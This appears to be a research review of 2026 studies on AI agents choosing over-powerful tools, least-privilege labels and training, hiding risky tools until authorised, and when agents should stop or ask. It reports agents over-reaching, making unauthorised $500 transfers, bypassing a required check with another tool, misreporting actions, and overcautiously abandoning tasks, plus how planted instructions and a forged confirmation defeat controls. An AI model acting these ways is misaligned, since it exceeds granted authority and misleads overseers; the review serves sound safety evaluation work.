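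In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on 544 scenarios. Each scenario offers six tools, any of which can finish the task alone, and three of which are more powerful than necessary. The agent has up to five turns. The weaker tools fail at first with temporary errors unrelated to permissions, such as a lost connection. A scenario counts as over-privileged if the agent uses a more powerful tool before trying all the weaker ones.

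Six of the eleven models over-reached in more than 30% of scenarios. The small open model Qwen3-8B did so in 64.9%, while GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed below 10%. Failures of weaker tools caused much of the over-reach. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in only 5 scenarios, after trying one weaker tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

Weaker tools fail far more often in this test than they would in most offices, so the over-reaching rates are probably too high for everyday work. But the counting rule misses some over-reaching. Once an agent has tried all three weaker tools, its use of a powerful one isn't counted, even though a second attempt at a weaker tool would have succeeded. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) reran the scenarios and counted both ways in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*. Kimi K2.5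 over-reached in 18.0% of scenarios by the official rule, but it used a powerful tool at some point in 87.3%.

The requests in these scenarios are fairly clear. *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also tested ten models on vaguer requests about email, online shopping and files. In the first part, the model picks one of 20 skills for each of 600 requests, based on short descriptions of the skills. In the second, each of 1,543 requests comes with an assigned skill and the full document stating what that skill permits, and the model picks tools from a list of about 60. The researchers ranked every skill and tool on a five-level scale of power but did not show the models this scale.

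| Choice | Kind of request | Failure rate across the ten models |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Clear | 3–17% |
| Skill | Wording suggests a wider scope than the task needs | 75–87% |
| Tools | Clear | 5–51% |
| Tools | A broader tool needs less information to run | 75–98% |
| Tools | The request is close to the skill's stated limit | 71–96% |

A failure here is either an over-privileged choice or an empty answer, and most failures were over-privileged choices. Claude Opus 4.7 had the lowest overall failure rate for skills, at 35.5%, and Qwen 3.6-Max had the lowest for tools, at 45.2%.

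Claude Sonnet 4.6 over-reached in only 2.6% of scenarios in the test by Yang and colleagues, but failed on 40.3% of FORTIS's skill choices. The wording of the requests probably explains most of this gap, because Sonnet chose the wrong skill on only 3.3% of FORTIS's clear requests. Recent models can evidently recognise a needlessly powerful option when they know exactly what the user wants. They do much worse when they have to infer the limits of the task, which users often leave unstated.

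The figures for tool choice need more caution. Any tool outside the smallest sufficient set counts as over-privilege, so an unnecessary lookup tool counts the same as an unnecessary bulk-deletion tool. Li and colleagues write that models almost never fail by being too cautious, but their definition of failure excludes selections with too few tools. Claude Opus 4.7 chose exactly the right tools for 26.1% of requests, failed by that definition on 47.4%, and chose too few tools to do the job on the remaining 26.5%.

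### Labels, instructions and training

The privilege-label study has four authors, three of whom also proposed elastic least privilege, which assumes that an agent will respond to a visible price. Their new experiment tests part of that assumption. It added a short label to each tool's description, giving the tool's type of access and a cost from 1 to 10, but did not enforce the labels. For example, the direct database tool was labeled "administer, cost 8/10".

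They ran eight models under five conditions: no help, labels, an instruction to follow least privilege and retry failed tools, both the labels and the instruction, and a control in which the notes gave each tool's typical response time. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of scenarios in which the model over-reached under the official rule, and the second is the percentage it completed without using any powerful tool.

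| Model | No help | Response times | Labels | Instruction | Labels and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4 / 18.8 | 42.5 / 19.5 | 19.1 / 21.5 | 9.9 / 39.5 | 2.9 / 51.1 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6 / 3.9 | 30.7 / 3.1 | 5.7 / 5.7 | 5.0 / 18.8 | 0.9 / 30.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0 / 5.5 | 21.7 / 6.1 | 5.5 / 14.2 | 3.9 / 19.9 | 1.7 / 30.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7 / 50.9 | 6.6 / 49.1 | 2.4 / 52.4 | 1.5 / 68.9 | 0.0 / 65.8 |

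The response times did not make any of these models more restrained, so the content of the labels matters, not just the extra text. The labels do not have to be exact, either. In a smaller test on two models, most of the effect remained when the researchers replaced 30% of the costs with random numbers.

Labels alone halved Qwen3.5-397B's over-reaching but barely increased the share of tasks it finished safely. They mostly delayed its use of a powerful tool. In one scenario, the model had to publish an article. Without help, it tried one weaker tool, got an error and switched to a powerful one. With labels, it tried all three weaker tools before using the same powerful one. Adding the instruction to the labels gave it an alternative, which was to retry the first weaker tool, and the retry worked.

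With the combination, the completion rate, counting tasks completed by any means, fell by about five percentage points for both Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi. DeepSeek's rate rose from 66.7% to 82.0%, because without help it often ended a scenario before calling any tool.

Ordinary safety training does not reliably teach this restraint. Yang and colleagues tested a method that trains agents to refuse harmful requests. It cut Qwen2.5-7B's score on a test of harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's rate of over-reaching rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed at privilege, which rewarded success with weaker tools and penalised switching too soon, worked better. It reduced Qwen3-8B's rate of over-reaching from 64.9% to 27.0%, with almost no change in its scores on general knowledge, mathematics and tool choice.

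*Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* applied a similar idea to Qwen3.5-4B, using 1,500 tasks in which the agent runs real commands in a sandbox. Each task has a reviewed limit on six kinds of authority, such as changing files or reading secrets, and training penalises anything beyond it. Software records forbidden attempts even when it blocks them. The main score, *safe success*, requires the agent to finish the task correctly without using excess authority.

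After training, safe success on 500 new tasks rose from 64.36% to 98.48%, mostly because the model completed more tasks. Of the 988 additional safe successes across 2,896 attempts, 879 came from completing more tasks and only 109 from using less excess authority, which the original model rarely used anyway. These results are from the best of three training runs. On a smaller set of tasks, that run scored 97.6% and the other two about 86%.

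The restraint the model had learned barely carried over to the 544 scenarios from Yang and colleagues, where the trained model over-reached in 45.0% and the original in 45.2%. Another 400 training tasks, half of them modelled on those scenarios, lowered the rate to 38.1%, and adding an explicit instruction lowered it to 26.7%. The model finished slightly more tasks after the extra training, so it wasn't over-reaching less just because it was doing less. Still, a company that trains an agent on its own tools can't assume the agent will show the same restraint with tools it has never seen.

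### Hiding risky tools until someone authorises them

*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) describes software that shows an agent only the tools it needs for its next step and hides the risky ones until a trusted check has taken place. For example, it hides the tool for sending email until a source other than the email's own text has confirmed the recipient.

For every tool, somebody has to write down what it needs, what it produces, how risky it is and who or what can authorise it. The software then looks for a route to the goal with the lowest score:

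*number of steps + λ × total risk*

A harmless tool has a risk of 0, one that makes reversible changes has a risk of 1, and one that sends, deletes or pays has a risk of 4. The setting *λ* determines how many extra steps the software will plan to avoid risk. If *λ* is 2, one irreversible action counts as much as eight extra steps. If *λ* is 0.5, it counts as only two, so the software will plan a risky shortcut when the safe route is three steps longer. The software then doesn't show the risky tool because nobody has authorised it, and the task stalls.

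Iyer and Babu tested this on 182 invented tasks with 100 tools. They used a simple program in place of a language model. The program obeys every planted instruction whenever the necessary tool is visible.

| What the agent can see | Risky tools visible per step | Planted instructions that worked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every tool | 26 | 100% | 100% |
| Tools useful for the next step | 0.20 | 25% | 100% |
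| The same, with authorisation, *λ* = 0.5 | 0.15 | 0% | 89% |
| The same, with authorisation, *λ* = 2 | 0.18 | 0% | 100% |

With *λ* at 0.5, the software blocked half the tasks that needed an authorised action. A designer who looked only at attacks would think the two settings equally good.

Seven real language models gave the same results as the program. Planted instructions worked 25% of the time without the authorisation check and never with it. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the models chose from very few visible tools at each step, often under a setting that forced them to call one. Iyer and Babu also show that the protection fails if an attacker's text can mark a recipient as confirmed. The method doesn't protect against a risky tool once it is authorised, or against a harmless tool returning private data.

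### How surplus text and tools affect accuracy

A language model may not ignore irrelevant information the way an ideal decision-maker could. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026) reviews studies in which models overlooked facts in the middle of a long input and lost accuracy when the input contained irrelevant, distracting or even empty text. Researchers call this decline *context rot*.

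*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) suggests that most of the performance lost in retrieval tasks as length grows comes from competing passages, which look like the answer but are not, rather than from length itself. The paper cites an earlier model in which, with more competitors, the best of them tends to match the question more closely, so the right passage needs a larger lead. This lead grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of competitors, so going from a thousand to a million raises it by about 41%.

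For the clinic-booking assistant, an old letter from the clinic that gives a cancelled appointment time may therefore do more harm than hundreds of unrelated newsletters. A relevance filter would remove the newsletters and keep the letter.

Crudely trimming an agent's context can make its performance fall faster as tasks get longer. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tested agents on tasks of increasing length with an ordinary context, a compressed one and one padded with extra text. Each doubling of the task's length cut the odds of success by about 36% with the ordinary context, 33% with padding and 50% with compression. Padded runs did worse than ordinary ones at every length, but they did not decline any faster. The paper attributes the decline mainly to the number of dependent steps, each of which can go wrong.

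A more obvious problem with long lists of tools is that their descriptions fill the context before any work begins. In *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026), the descriptions of 120 networking tools came to more than 166,000 tokens, or pieces of words, for some Qwen models. Qwen3-MAX took over 100 seconds to choose a tool and fill in its inputs. As the list grew, the share of requests where the model called no tool rose from 8% to 19%.

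Strong models handle long tool lists better, though not perfectly. In *TRACER* (2026), software picked 5 of 128 tools to show at each step, and three of four models chose more accurately from the short list than from the full one, including GPT-5.4, which gained 4.7 percentage points. On a set of banking tasks, however, GPT-5.4 and Grok-4 did better with the full list, by 3.4 and 2.1 points over the best short one. For models like these, a long list no longer reliably hurts performance, so cost and risk are now stronger reasons to shorten it.

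Even a very short list of tools can contain distractions. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the right tool 93.1% of the time when software adjusted the length of the list to the request, and 87.1% when the list always had five tools. But a short list can also leave out the tool the task needs. With 3,251 tools to choose from, a fixed list of five included the right one for only 64.7% of requests. The adjustable list did slightly worse overall, at 61.9%, although it included the right tool in some hard cases where the fixed list always missed it.

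Making the list longer solves that problem but brings back the first one. In an example from *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026), a keyword search gave a model either 10 or 100 items. The longer list raised the chance of including something useful from 94% to 100%, but the model's accuracy fell from 66% to 50%.

### When a needed fact is missing

Any system that limits access will sometimes withhold something the agent needs, as Noyan's classifier did for a fifth of its test tasks. The outcome then depends on whether the agent notices. *AgentHabit* (2026) sorts agents' responses to missing information into five kinds. The clinic-booking assistant could show any of them if it lacked the referral number.

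| Response | What the assistant does |
|---|---|
| Asks and waits | Asks the user for the number before filling in the form |
| Proceeds and asks | Fills in the other boxes while asking for the number |
| States an assumption | Uses the number from an old letter and tells the user |
| Hides an assumption | Uses the old number without mentioning it |
| Leaves it out | Submits the form with an empty box and doesn't mention it |

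The last two are the most dangerous for an access system, because nobody learns that the restriction caused a problem.

*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) presents a controlled test of whether agents ask for the information they need, using 43 planning tasks such as routing vehicles and assigning nurses. The agent receives a request and incomplete records, while a simulated person holds several further facts, for instance that vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00. The agent can ask questions, use optimisation software and submit a plan. The agent is told that only its first plan counts.

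A plan's loss runs from 0 for the best possible plan to 1 for one that nobody could carry out. The value of knowing a fact is then

the minimum over all plans of *max(loss if the fact is false, loss if the fact is true)*

The value of asking for a fact is the loss that remains under the safest plan an agent could make without asking. If the same plan is best whatever the answer, the value is zero. The researchers paired facts that mattered with similar ones that did not. In one task, vehicle 1's return time changes the best plan but vehicle 2's does not, although both sound equally important. A model that understands its task should ask about vehicle 1.

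| Model | Questions per task | Unworkable first plans | Unworkable final plans | Loss of first plan | Loss with all facts supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 42% | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 44% | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 44% | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 58% | 0.98 | 0.17 |

When GPT-6.1 Sol was given all the facts, its plans were nearly perfect (last column). Without them, more than half of its first plans were impossible to carry out, even though it asked roughly eight questions per task. The three models that asked regularly learned 39% to 52% of the relevant facts and 32% to 41% of the irrelevant facts that resembled them. On the largest tasks, they learned the irrelevant facts at least as often as the relevant ones.

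The simulated person answers only questions about a specific vehicle, nurse or other object, so asking "Is there anything else I should know?" gets no useful reply. In this respect the test is harder than working with many users, who would answer that question. But a database that releases records only on request works in much the same way, and the 9/11 Commission saw this problem among analysts.

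Agents could revise a rejected plan twice, which helped them recover, but how much a rejection helps depends on what it contains. Tang and colleagues also had 19 people play the person who has the facts. After a wrong plan, 43% of these people's replies left out the fact that would have corrected it. A language model playing the same role without special calibration left it out only 7% of the time, so tests with simulated users can make recovery look easier than it is. Access systems could avoid some of this problem by naming the missing permission when they refuse a request, unless the name itself would reveal a secret.

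Evidence from other tasks supports the same conclusion. *ACCORD* (2026) examined 60 failed runs by GPT-5-mini, 30 in everyday apps and 30 in simulated household chores. The agent had changed something before obtaining the information it needed in 11 of the app runs and 8 of the household runs. The sample is small, and GPT-5-mini is a modest model. *OptionWorld* (2026) classified 2,096 failures by six systems acting as long-term personal assistants. The main problem was missing or unassembled information in 30.2% of the failures and restrictions the agents had imposed on themselves in 18.9%. An agent may therefore behave as though it has too little access even when nobody has restricted it.

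### Stopping, and working around the limit

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents recognize when they should not act. It contains 263 pairs of tasks for agents with simulated tools. One task in each pair is possible. The other has a single change that means the agent should refuse or ask, such as a missing detail, a missing tool or a tool that fails. A model passes a pair only if it handles both versions correctly.

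Under this scoring, an agent that always acts or always refuses gets one side of every pair wrong and scores zero. An agent that ignores the content and acts with probability *p* passes a pair with probability *p × (1 − p)*, which is at most 25%.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of 17 models, passed 59.5% of pairs. On average, the models handled 80.6% of the possible tasks correctly but only 59.1% of those where they should have stopped. They passed 67% of pairs involving a missing tool and about 51% of those involving a missing detail. An agent can easily invent a missing date or recipient, whereas without a suitable tool it often finds that it can't continue. Withholding a fact may therefore be riskier than withholding a tool, unless the agent also learns that something is missing.

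When the models should have stopped, they refused or asked properly in 59.9% of runs. In another 17.8%, they did no harm but gave no clear sign that they had stopped. In 19.7%, they went ahead. In the remaining 2.6%, they either acted and then told the user they had not, or cancelled one flight before discovering that they couldn't book another.

When a required verification tool was missing, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 acknowledged the problem, then made unauthorised transfers of $500. Claude Opus 4.7 used a different tool to get past a required check. The models had permission to use those tools, so a system that relies on an agent to stop when a check is missing also needs a control on the action itself.

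Models released since this test may do better, but progress at completing tasks is weak evidence that they do. When a given model completed the possible version of a task, it was slightly less likely to succeed on the version where it should have stopped. Newer Claude and Gemini models got better at stopping, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models completed more tasks but got worse at stopping.

### How to score a restriction

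A system can reach a very low rate of over-privilege by doing almost nothing, as one case in the label experiment by Parkinson and colleagues clearly shows.

| Model and condition | Over-reached | Completed the task | Completed it without a powerful tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no help | 1.5% | 19.9% | 11.9% |
| GPT-5.2, instruction | 1.5% | 73.7% | 68.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, labels | 3.9% | 45.2% | 41.4% |

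Claude and GPT-5.2 are equally safe by the measure in the first column, but GPT-5.2 finished nearly four times as many tasks. Claude usually tried each weaker tool once, received three errors and reported the failure to the user, often explaining that it had deliberately avoided the powerful tools. Stopping there is reasonable if the user is present to tell it to try again, but useless in a job that runs overnight. Claude used a powerful tool in about 40% of the tasks it finished. Llama's low rate is partly accidental, because after an error it often called tools that did not exist.

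A fair evaluation of a restriction would therefore run the same tasks with and without it and report five things together:

- **Task success.** This is the share of tasks the agent finishes correctly. A correctly formatted tool call is not enough, as the failed map requests in the ToolMinimize test showed.
- **Wrongful refusals.** These are legitimate tasks that fail because the system withheld something or the agent stopped without good reason. Iyer and Babu's badly tuned setting would look excellent without this figure.
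- **Interruptions.** This is how often the agent has to ask the user something. An agent that asks about everything can avoid both errors and refusals.
- **Delay.** This includes extra steps, computing time and waiting for approval. In the tests with seven language models, Iyer and Babu's authorisation check used about 17% more tokens than the same system without it.
- **Exposure.** This covers what the agent could do and what it actually read, including in failed runs.

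Combined scores such as safe success and paired accuracy are harder to game than a rate of over-privilege, but agents with similar combined scores can still differ in ways that matter to a buyer. In AgentAbstain, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 passed almost the same share of pairs. Gemini correctly handled 90.5% of the tasks that could be done and 65.4% of those where it should have stopped, while Opus scored 76.5% and 79.0%.

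If only 10 of 1,000 requests in an office called for the agent to stop, then at those rates Gemini would mishandle about 94 of the 990 legitimate requests and three or four of the 10. Opus would mishandle about 233 legitimate requests and two of the 10. Gemini is the better choice if mishandling one of the 10 means a badly formatted report. If it means an irreversible payment, preventing one or two of those might justify Opus's 139 additional failures on legitimate requests.
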